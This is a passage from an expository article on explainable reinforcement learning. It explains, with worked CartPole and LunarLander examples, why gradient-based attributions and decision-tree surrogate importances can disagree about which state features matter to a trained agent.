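# Why gradient attribution and tree surrogates disagree about what matters to a reinforcement-learning agent

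## What does it mean for an input to matter to a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes so as to get more of them. If the program is a neural network, training produces thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of reasons. People who want to know what the program responds to therefore often score each of its inputs. One way is to differentiate the network, which shows how its output changes when an input changes. Another is to train a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to copy the network's choices, and then score each input by how much the questions about it help to sort those choices.

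The two methods can disagree badly. For agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, a task with only four inputs, a gradient method ranked the cart's position first and a tree ranked it last. An engineer deciding whether the position sensor was worth its cost would get opposite answers, even if both calculations were correct. The methods can disagree partly because "matters" has several meanings.

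### Agents, states and returns

The *agent* is the trained system. At each step it observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* (a single number) and arrives in a new state. This repeats until the *episode* ends, for instance because the pole the agent was balancing has fallen. The agent's *policy* is the function that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) call the individual numbers that make up a state, such as a vehicle's velocity, *state features*. Gradient attribution and tree surrogates disagree about how much these features matter to the agent.

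Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from the current step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward received 100 steps from now is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

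In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation lists four state features (cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity) and two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the reward as one point for each step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) gives the limits as 12 degrees from upright for the pole and 2.4 units from the centre of the track for the cart. Episodes also end after 200 or 500 steps, depending on the version.

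The physics of the pole is the same everywhere on the track, so the cart's position is irrelevant to keeping the pole upright over the next half-second, and matters only because the track has ends. A questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) stated that "in theory" the action should not depend on the cart's position, and asked readers whether the models they were shown had that property. One of those models, a short set of rules, did use position, pushing right whenever the cart was within 0.34 of the centre and no earlier rule applied.

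Other CartPole trees differ just as much. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) extracted a small tree from a control policy. That tree pushes right exactly when pole velocity is at least −0.286 and pole angle is at least −0.071, and it does not use cart position. The tree policy in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* splits on cart position first, at about −0.9 and 0.9, and uses the other three features to balance the pole in the middle region. These trees do not contradict one another, because they describe different controllers, and a controller can do reasonably well at CartPole whether or not it relies much on cart position. The importance of cart position therefore depends on the particular agent.

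In LunarLander, the other common test task, the agent must land a small spacecraft on a pad. The state has eight features: horizontal position, vertical position, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, tilt angle, angular velocity, and two contact signals, one for each leg, that are 1 when the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The four actions are firing the main engine, firing the left engine, firing the right engine, and doing nothing. The agent gains points for a gentle approach and a safe landing, and loses points for burning fuel and crashing.

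### How DQN and PPO agents choose

Most of the agents in this literature are trained with one of two methods. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in the state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the largest value. The networks can be small. For *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark for explanation methods, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained DQN agents for CartPole and LunarLander with three fully connected layers and 64 hidden units.

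Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent samples an action from those probabilities or, in many evaluations, takes the most probable one. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more return than expected, and limits how far a single update can shift the policy.

An input can change an agent's value estimates without changing its action. Suppose a DQN agent gives a left push the value 48.2 and a right push 48.9, so it pushes right. If moving the cart toward the edge lowers both values by 5, the agent still pushes right. Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's *behaviour*, meaning which action it takes, from its *predictions*, meaning its estimates of what will follow. A score computed from one Q-value explains a prediction, but to explain the choice one would have to look at the gap between the two values.

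### One state or many, scores or ranks

An *attribution* is a score for each feature with respect to one output in one state. In the terms of *ReCCoVER* (2022), a paper on agents that rely on spurious correlations, it is a *local* explanation, since it concerns a single decision. A *global importance* is one score per feature over many states. The usual way to get from one to the other is to average. *CDT* (2020), which trains tree-shaped policies, averages the scores from each time step over an episode or several episodes. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this with gradients for an agent that runs industrial air compressors. If $a_j(s_i)$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in state $s_i$, the global score is typically

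$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_j(s_i)|$$

Choosing to take absolute values before averaging can change a feature's score. A feature that raises the output by 0.4 in half the states and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half scores 0.4 with absolute values and zero without them.

An input's average importance also depends on which states are included. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) computed importances step by step for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) playing CartPole. Pole angular velocity ranked first throughout. Cart position scored high at the start of an episode and then faded, so its average over the opening steps would be higher than its average over whole episodes. The forest was the policy itself, with no network behind it, but the choice of states can affect any averaged score in this way.

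A *ranking* keeps the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. On LunarLander, the same forest method put vertical position first "by far", but a ranking doesn't show how large that lead was. If four features score 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, a slightly different sample of states could put any of the top three first, and a reader who sees only the ranks would take that for a serious disagreement. People still compare rankings, which is reasonable because a derivative and a tree's importance score are in different units, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

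### The network and its copy

A gradient is computed from the agent's network, while a tree's importances come from a second model, the *surrogate*, trained to imitate that network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes surrogates from policies that are readable from the start. It lists 34 works that build surrogates, and half of them use decision trees.

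The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is *surrogate fidelity*, which is how often, or how closely, its output matches the network's. High fidelity does not guarantee that the surrogate performs like the network. In *ReShap* (2026), a tree agreed with a LunarLander DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, a much simpler model, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the return. The DQN agent was one of the weaker ones in the study, so there was room to improve on it. Agreement counts every state equally, but a few wrong choices near the ground can make a lander crash.

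*Faithfulness*, by contrast, is a property of the explanation. It is how well the scores reflect what the network itself depends on. Some papers use "fidelity" for surrogate fidelity and others use it for faithfulness. *On Explainability of Reinforcement Learning-Based Machine Learning Agents* (Hachaj and Piekarczyk, 2025) uses it for closeness to the explained model's predictions, which is surrogate fidelity. Xiong and colleagues use it for the match between an explanation and the agent's actual rationale, which is faithfulness.

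A copy of a trained network can match many of its actions while relying on different features. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a PPO agent to manage a simulated electricity grid, then trained a decision tree and a random forest to imitate it. All three were tested with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across states and measures how much worse the model performs. The top feature for the PPO network was the load on one particular power line. For both copies, it was a switch setting that determines which busbar (a connection point inside a substation) a certain piece of equipment is attached to. Since the test was the same each time, the disagreement must come from the models rather than from comparing a gradient with a tree score. The paper argues that this is not necessarily a flaw, because grid operators think in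 terms of switch settings and may find the tree easier to audit. That is a good reason to let the tree run the grid, but if the network still runs it, an audit of the tree could miss the features that drive the network's actions.

### Four meanings of "matters"

The statement "cart position matters to this agent" could mean any of the following:

- a small change in cart position would move the network's output;
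- knowing the cart position helps to predict which action the agent takes;
- replacing the cart position with another value would change the action;
- the agent would earn less without the cart position.

Common methods answer different versions of this question. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the agent's output is to small changes in an input. A tree surrogate's importance scores measure how much each input helps the tree predict the agent's behavior. Masking and shuffling tests replace input values and measure how the model's output changes. Measuring the effect on the return requires running whole episodes.

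Sensitivity describes how the network behaves near one state, and the small change it refers to may never occur. For example, LunarLander's contact signals, which show whether each leg is touching the ground, are always 0 or 1. The derivative with respect to a contact signal describes the effect of a tiny change, such as from 0 to 0.01, but the network may respond quite differently when the signal jumps from 0 to 1.

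A feature can help predict the agent's actions even if the network ignores it, because its predictive value depends only on the recorded states and actions. In CartPole, each push to the right accelerates the cart rightward and swings the pole leftward, so the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity carry some of the same information. A tree could therefore predict the actions well by splitting on cart velocity even if the network used only the pole's features. The network could also use a feature that the tree never needs.

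Replacement uses the network again. In a state with the cart at 0.1, we can change the position to 2.0, leave the other three features alone, and check whether the push reverses. An agent might respond to position only near the ends of the track. The derivative at 0.1 would then be close to zero, but the replacement would still flip the action. The result depends on the replacement value, however, and a competent agent may almost never reach 2.0.

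A flipped action may not reduce the agent's reward, though. With the pole nearly upright, an agent that pushes left instead of right can usually correct itself one step later, while the same mistake with the pole at 11 degrees may end the episode. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that different network outputs can lead to the same reward, so matching actions explains the neural network more than it explains the agent. This is its main objection to explanations that aim to reproduce an agent's actions. Its agents worked from images, but the argument also applies to other inputs. Beechey and colleagues go further and say that earlier explanations based on Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among features, which the popular SHAP method uses) do not explain outcomes at all.

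The gap between an input's influence on actions and its influence on return may often be small. *Evaluation of SHAP for RL* (2024) found a significant correlation between SHAP importance and the agent's return in most of the environments it tested. The notable exceptions were mainly fragile environments, where a small change in action can cause catastrophic failure.

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* describes a tree that learned a reward function for CartPole from human preferences. The tree learned that small pole angles are good, but it learned no clear boundary for where the cart should stay. Agents trained on this faulty reward still did well in the standard task, because trying not to tip the pole is nearly enough. So the limits on cart position seem to add little to the return in ordinary CartPole, at least as a training signal.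 This result doesn't show whether a given network would earn less with its position input removed, since a network can come to rely on a feature that the task hardly requires.

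## What does gradient attribution measure?

A gradient method takes one of the network's outputs, such as the Q-value of pushing right, and calculates how fast it would change if each input changed slightly. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so the chain rule gives these derivatives exactly. Training uses the same calculation, so the software already exists. One backward pass through the network scores every feature in a state.

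### Three formulas and a small calculation

Let $F$ be the chosen output and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the state. The *plain gradient* gives feature $i$ the score

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the change in the output per unit of change in the feature, for very small changes. *Input × gradient* multiplies it by the feature's current value:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

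The idea comes from linear models, where people multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see how much that term adds to the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this product as a reasonable starting point and then propose *integrated gradients*. Their method compares the state with a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. It averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the state, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

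$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, cart position $p$ and pole angle $\theta$ in radians, and its output is $F = p^2 + 5\theta$. In the state $p = 1$, $\theta = 0.1$, the output is 1.5. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the three methods give these scores:

| Method | Cart position | Pole angle | Sum |
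|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Input × gradient | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the position a score of 1 and the angle a score of 0.5. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the position is $\alpha$ and the derivative with respect to it is $2\alpha$. That derivative averages 1 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and the position moves by 1, so its score is 1 × 1 = 1. The derivative with respect to the angle is 5 everywhere, and the angle moves by 0.1, so its score is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

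Even in this small example, the ranking depends on the formula. The plain gradient ranks the angle first because a radian of tilt would change the output more than a unit of position would. The other two formulas rank position first because the cart is one unit from the centre and the pole has hardly tilted.

Only integrated gradients add up to the output, and this is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the derivative at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

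$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called *completeness*, and it holds for any function that is smooth almost everywhere, including ordinary neural networks. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and completeness provides a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right difference, and they recommend adding points if the scores do not sum to it. In the toy example, using 20 points gives position a score of 1.05, and all the scores sum to 1.55.

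Input × gradient has no such guarantee. It is integrated gradients with a zero baseline, except that the gradient is taken only at the state itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that it satisfies completeness only if the function is linear.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the state at (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line between the two points. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients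 are the only method of their kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report these counterexamples and give new sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

### Choosing an output to differentiate

An image classifier has an obvious output to explain, the score of the class it predicts, but an agent has several candidates. The action itself can't be used because a greedy choice is a step function of the state, with a derivative that is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the action switches. Gradient attribution therefore has to differentiate a smoother quantity used to choose the action.

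For a DQN agent, gradient attribution is usually applied to the Q-value of the chosen action. *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) applies integrated gradients to the highest Q-value of agents that add and remove virtual machines. But a feature that shifts all the Q-values together without changing the agent's choice still receives attribution when the gradient is taken of a single Q-value.

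Take a cart in the left half of the track, so that $p$ lies between −2.4 and 0, and suppose that the network has learned

$$Q_{\text{left}} = 50 + 5p - 3\theta, \qquad Q_{\text{right}} = 50 + 5p + 3\theta$$

At $p = -1$ and $\theta = 0.1$, $Q_{\text{left}}$ is 44.7 and $Q_{\text{right}}$ is 45.3, so the agent pushes right. The gradient of $Q_{\text{right}}$ is 5 for position and 3 for angle, so position ranks first. But moving the cart toward the centre raises both values equally, so position never affects the choice within this half of the track. The gradient of the difference, $Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{left}} = 6\theta$, is 0 for position and 6 for angle.

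Both answers are valid, but attributing the chosen action's score explains a prediction, while attributing the difference between two actions' scores explains a choice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the general criticism that attributing the chosen action's score does not explain why the agent preferred that action to the others. Attributing the difference does explain this, but with more than two actions, someone must choose which alternative to compare against. When a LunarLander agent fires its main engine, there are three alternatives, and the features that favour the main engine over doing nothing may not be the ones that favour it over the left engine.

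A PPO agent outputs a *logit* for each action, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function of the input to all the logits can therefore change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. They conclude that the gradient of a single logit means little by itself. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier. Altering the network this way greatly changed the heatmap for the location of a soccer ball when the heatmap method used logits, but left it unchanged when the method used probabilities.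 Both papers studied classifiers, but the algebra is the same for a policy network.

The argument applies only partly to Q-values. The part that all the Q-values share is the network's estimate of how well things are going, and training pushes it toward a definite number, whereas the part that all the logits share is arbitrary. In CartPole, this shared part may also make up most of each Q-value, as in the example above, where the values are near 45 and differ by 0.6.

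Differentiating a probability removes the shared part but adds a weighting. With two actions,

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{right}}}{\partial x_i} = P_{\text{right}} \, (1 - P_{\text{right}}) \, \frac{\partial (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}})}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradients of the probability and of the logit difference rank the features identically within one state, but may rank them differently when averaged over many states. With two actions, the probability gradient is the logit-difference gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one action. This factor is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, so an average of probability gradients mostly reflects the states where the choice was close. That weighting may be what the user wants, but a paper should disclose it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity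 Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that attribution papers often don't make clear whether they use logits or probabilities, and that test results for gradient methods fluctuate considerably with this choice.

PPO networks usually have a second output, the *state value*, which estimates the return from the current state under the agent's policy. Its gradient measures how sensitive this estimate is to each input, but does not directly measure how the inputs affect the agent's choice of action.

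### SARFA: isolating what is specific to one action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for distinguishing features that matter to a particular action from those that affect the value of every action. Its main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods marked it as important for the bishop move.

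Their method, called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), does not use derivatives. It changes one feature, for instance by removing a piece, and compares the Q-values before and after. First it passes the Q-values through a softmax and records how much the probability of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat{a}) - P(s', \hat{a})$$

where $s'$ is the changed state. If all the Q-values drop together, as they do without White's queen, $\Delta p$ is close to zero. Puri and colleagues call this property *specificity*.

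The second step concerns *relevance*. A change could also reshuffle the other actions among themselves, and the method counts this against the feature. It leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining ones, and measures how far their distribution has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

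$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2 K \Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a feature needs both to score well.

In the CartPole example, moving the cart from −1 to 0 raises both Q-values by 5, so $\Delta p = 0$ and position scores zero. Changing the angle from 0.1 to 0 lowers the probability of pushing right from 0.646 to 0.5, and the angle scores about 0.25. The relevance part has no effect here because CartPole has only two actions. Leaving out the chosen action leaves a single action whose probability is always 1, so $D_{KL}$ is always zero. The relevance part could matter in LunarLander, which has four actions.

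The softmax also makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the example by ten would multiply the Q-values by ten and leave the agent's behavior unchanged, but it would raise the score for the angle from 0.25 to about 0.66.

The evidence for SARFA comes mostly from chess. Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles to forty players. The players solved 72% of them with SARFA's highlighting, 57% with none, and 41% and 25% with the highlighting of two earlier methods. So SARFA marked pieces that helped people find the right move. A strong engine's choice probably depends on those same pieces, but a weaker agent could rely on irrelevant ones, and a faithful explanation of its choice would then be a poor guide to solving the puzzle.

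### Continuous actions

Some agents choose amounts, such as the torque of a motor, instead of picking from a list. The probability of any exact amount is then zero, so there is no action probability to explain. Beechey and colleagues suggest explaining the average action, which they divide among the features with Shapley values. A common policy for such tasks draws the action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean $\mu(s)$ supplied by the network. This mean is the average action, and one can also explain it by differentiating it with respect to the features.

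If the network also sets the spread of the agent's actions, a feature could increase that spread without changing the mean, and this score would miss it. If the agent has several motors, each has its own mean and therefore its own ranking of the features. Adding up the absolute gradients across motors gives a single ranking, but the motor with the largest numerical range will dominate it. Separate rankings are safer unless the motors share a natural scale.

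### When zero is a meaningful state

Integrated gradients need a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and produces an output near zero. For images, they use a black picture, which contains no objects and produces a score near zero for most classes.

An agent's state seldom has such a baseline. In CartPole, all zeros means a motionless cart at the centre of the track with the pole upright. This is the best possible state and its Q-values are high, so scores relative to it measure departures from perfect balance. Measuring those departures is sensible, but it has little to do with features being absent. In LunarLander, all zeros means a craft at rest at the height of the pad with neither leg touching the ground, which should hardly ever happen.

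A zero baseline also gives zero attribution to any feature whose current value is zero. While the lander is in the air, both contact signals are 0, so input × gradient and zero-baseline integrated gradients give them no credit, even though the agent may well be firing its engine because the legs have not touched down.

The choice of origin also affects some attributions. Suppose an engineer measures the cart's position from the left end of the track instead of the centre, and adjusts the first layer of the toy network so that its output stays the same in every situation. A position of 1 becomes 3.4. The plain gradient is still 2, but input × gradient goes from 2 to 6.8. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline go from 1 to −4.76, because the baseline now puts the cart at the left end. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found this behaviour in image networks. It compared two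 networks that gave identical outputs, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and one for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Plain gradients matched, but input × gradient and zero-baseline integrated gradients did not. Integrated gradients did match when the baseline was a black image in both codings, so choosing a situation as the baseline and then expressing it in the network's input units avoids the problem.

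The choice of baseline depends on the comparison the user wants to make. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice can affect the result, using the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature one half. From (1, 0), they give the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. The average state is another common baseline, but it can be a state that never occurs, such as one in which a leg is 10% in contact with the ground.

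### Averaging over noise or over baselines

Several methods replace a single calculation with an average. *SmoothGrad* adds small random noise to the state many times and averages the gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network if the gradients keep their signs. That interpretation fails if one takes absolute values before averaging. The user has to choose the amount of noise, and for an agent with mixed inputs, the same amount could be trivial for one sensor and enormous for another.

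*GradientSHAP* draws many baselines from real data and picks a random point on the line from each baseline to the state. It multiplies the derivative at each point by the difference between the state and the baseline, then averages the results. In effect, it averages integrated gradients over many baselines, which removes the need to pick one.

*DeepSHAP* also compares the state with a set of background states, but it uses finite differences instead of derivatives. It measures how far each neuron's activation differs from its value in the background state, then assigns credit for those differences back through the network to the inputs. The resulting scores approximate SHAP values under the simplifying assumption that features vary independently. In most agents, features don't vary independently, so the scores can reflect combinations of values that the agent would never encounter.

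### From single states to a ranking

The usual next step is to average the absolute scores over many states, which Małota and colleagues did over hundreds of predictions. Their DQN agent relied mainly on three of seven inputs: average processor use, the 90th percentile of processor use, and the share of virtual machines already running. A PPO agent with memory relied mostly on the last of these. They then removed a measure of recent waiting time, which the PPO agent hardly used, and trained a new agent. The new agent performed comparably, and its scores for the other inputs were almost the same. This is good evidence that the task does not require the removed input, but weaker evidence about whether the first network used it, since the second network learned from the start to do without it.

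The states usually come from the agent's own episodes, which can produce odd results if the agent's behaviour lacks variety. *ReShap* averaged absolute SHAP values over states from 1,000 episodes of Ms. Pac-Man. One of its agents took the same action throughout, and all its features scored close to zero because there was no variation in the action to attribute to them.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked what agents respond to during training, using a fixed set of 50 states. Because the inputs were fixed, any change in the scores had to come from the network's weights. They got similar results when they drew new states at each evaluation. A fixed set is better for comparing two agents or two methods, because otherwise a difference in the states can be mistaken for a difference in importance.

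Averaging absolute values discards the direction of the effect. A sensible agent might push right near the left end of the track and left near the right end. A faulty agent might push right whenever the cart is far from the centre. Cart position could have the same average absolute score for both agents, and only the signs, read alongside the positions, would reveal the fault.

### How far the methods differ from one another

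Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, applied DeepSHAP and input × gradient to the same agent, which schedules part of a factory for a German maker of household appliances. At each step, the agent chooses which of eight products to make next. Its inputs are the stock and demand for each product, how full the storage buffer is, and eight signals that indicate which product was made last. Based on the agent's rewards, the researchers expected it to make products that were running short and to avoid switching products unnecessarily.

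For product 5, the one the agent made most often, input × gradient gave these scores:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Stock of product 5 | −0.17 |
| Stock of product 8 | 0.12 |
| Product 5 made last | 0.10 |
| Demand for product 5 to the end of the period | 0.08 |
| Stock of product 1 | 0.07 |

The signs make sense, since a large stock of product 5 is a reason not to make more of it, and a large stock of product 8 leaves the station free to make product 5. DeepSHAP gave both inputs the same signs but apparently ranked the inputs differently. The discussion of its results seems to go in order of importance. It starts with whether product 5 was the last product the station made, and covers the stock of product 5 only after several other inputs. Three of those inputs indicate whether the last product was 8, 1 or 7, and none of the three is in the top ten for input × gradient.

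The formulas probably explain part of this. Each of those signals is 0 in most states. Input × gradient multiplies by the input, so it gives a signal no credit when its value is 0. DeepSHAP compares the 0 with the background states, so it can credit the fact that product 8 did *not* come last.

In data from a second week, when the agent made only products 4 and 5, DeepSHAP again matched the researchers' expectations, and input × gradient partly contradicted them. Fischer and colleagues judged DeepSHAP more suitable, partly because it matched their expectations more often. This standard is risky because an agent may not work as its designers expect, and an explanation that always looked reasonable would hide this. They also had to rebuild the network to apply either method, and the rebuilt version's choices differed from the original's in five cases.

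Such disagreement is also common outside reinforcement learning. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. An experiment that compares "the gradient ranking" with a tree's ranking therefore tests only one of a family of methods that often disagree with each other. Beylier and colleagues sensibly repeated their main results with several methods.

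### Inputs that the network ignores

Gradient methods have an advantage that tree surrogates lack, because they take derivatives of the network itself. If the network's output does not depend on an input, the plain gradient for that input is exactly zero in every state. Input × gradient and integrated gradients also give that input a score of zero, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues adopt as an axiom. They also require that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores, even if their weights differ, and gradients meet that requirement too.

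A feature that the network ignores always has a zero gradient, but a zero gradient in one state does not prove that the network ignores the feature, because the output may be flat at that point. Some Shapley-based scores do not guarantee a zero score for ignored features. *ReShap*, for example, fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, so an ignored feature can receive a nonzero score if it carries information about a feature that the network does use.

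The correlations that mislead a surrogate cannot create a gradient. If the network's weights on cart position were all zero, the gradient for position would be zero even if position predicted every action in the recorded episodes. Trained networks rarely ignore an input completely, so a useless sensor tends to get a small score rather than zero.

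## What does feature importance in a tree surrogate measure?

Fitting a tree surrogate requires no access to the network's weights. It needs only a record of states and of what the network did in them, so the importance scores describe how well each feature predicts the network's behaviour in that record. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes and record every state together with the network's action.
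2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state features.
3. Measure surrogate fidelity on states that the fitting did not use.
4. Calculate a score for each feature from the fitted tree.

Each step involves choices that can change the ranking. In step 2, for example, the tree can predict Q-values instead of actions. Its scores then reflect what predicts the network's Q-values, including the part that all the actions share, as the gradient of a single Q-value does.

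### How CART chooses its splits

The standard algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the recorded states in one group. It tries splitting the group on every feature, at every threshold between two observed values, and keeps the split that leaves the actions least mixed in the two resulting groups. It then splits those groups in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth. The final groups are the tree's *leaves*, and each leaf predicts its most common action.

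CART usually measures mixing with *Gini impurity*. If $p_a$ is the share of a group's states in which the network took action $a$, then

$$G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

This is the chance that two states drawn at random from the group have different actions. It is 0 if the network always did the same thing and 0.5 if two actions are equally common. A split of $n$ states into groups of $n_L$ and $n_R$ reduces impurity by

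$$\Delta = G - \frac{n_L}{n} G_L - \frac{n_R}{n} G_R$$

The *impurity importance* of a feature adds up these reductions over all the splits on that feature. Each split counts in proportion to the share of all $N$ states that reach it:

$$I_j = \sum_{v \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_v}{N} \, \Delta_v$$

Suppose an agent plays CartPole for 1,000 steps, and its pushes depend on the pole as follows:

| Pole rotates | Pole leans | Left pushes | Right pushes |
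|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 450 | 0 |
| left | right | 30 | 120 |
| right | left | 20 | 130 |
| right | right | 0 | 250 |

The impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting on the direction of rotation (the sign of the pole's angular velocity) gives one group of 600 states with impurity 0.32 and another of 400 with impurity 0.095. The reduction is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.095 = 0.27. Splitting on the lean (the sign of the pole's angle) would reduce impurity by 0.241, so CART splits on rotation first.

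The best next split divides the 600 left-rotating states by the pole's angle. One group contains only left pushes, and the other has 30 left and 120 right, so the impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.08. Since 60% of the states reach this split, the reduction of 0.24 adds 0.144 to the angle's importance.

If the tree stops there, angular velocity has 65% of the total importance, angle has 35%, and cart position and cart velocity have none. The tree pushes left only when the pole is both leaning and rotating left, and its action matches the network's in 95% of the states.

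Small changes in the network's actions can change this ranking. Suppose the network had acted differently in 12 of the 1,000 states, with six fewer left pushes in the second row of the table and six more in the third. CART would then split on the pole's angle first and give it 63% of the importance. The new tree would still push left only when the pole rotates left and leans left, so both trees would choose the same action in every state. Their importance scores differ because impurity importance depends on the order in which a tree applies its tests. Integrated gradients, by contrast, give equal scores to networks that compute the same function.

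### How VIPER changes the data

A tree that copies the network imperfectly can drift into states the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER. It first fits a tree to states from the network's episodes. Then it runs the tree in the environment, records the states the tree reaches, and labels them with the actions the network would have taken. It adds these to the data, fits a new tree and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

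Collecting states this way comes from an older method, DAgger. VIPER's own contribution is to give more weight to states in which a mistake could be expensive. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the network and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. If the agent values a right push at 48.9 and a left push at 48.2, the weight is 0.7. If the pole is about to fall and the values are 9 and 2, the weight is 7. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears ten times as often as the first.

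Ordinary impurity importance measures how much a feature helps predict the network's actions in typical states. VIPER gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most, so those states have more influence on the scores. Suppose the cart is near the end of the track in 5% of the states, and each of those states has ten times the weight of any other. Together they make up about a third of the data that CART receives. If cart position helps predict the action only in those states, its importance could rise a great deal even though the network has not changed.

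Episodes run by the tree can also shift the scores. If an early tree lets the cart drift off-centre, the data will contain more off-centre states than the network produced.

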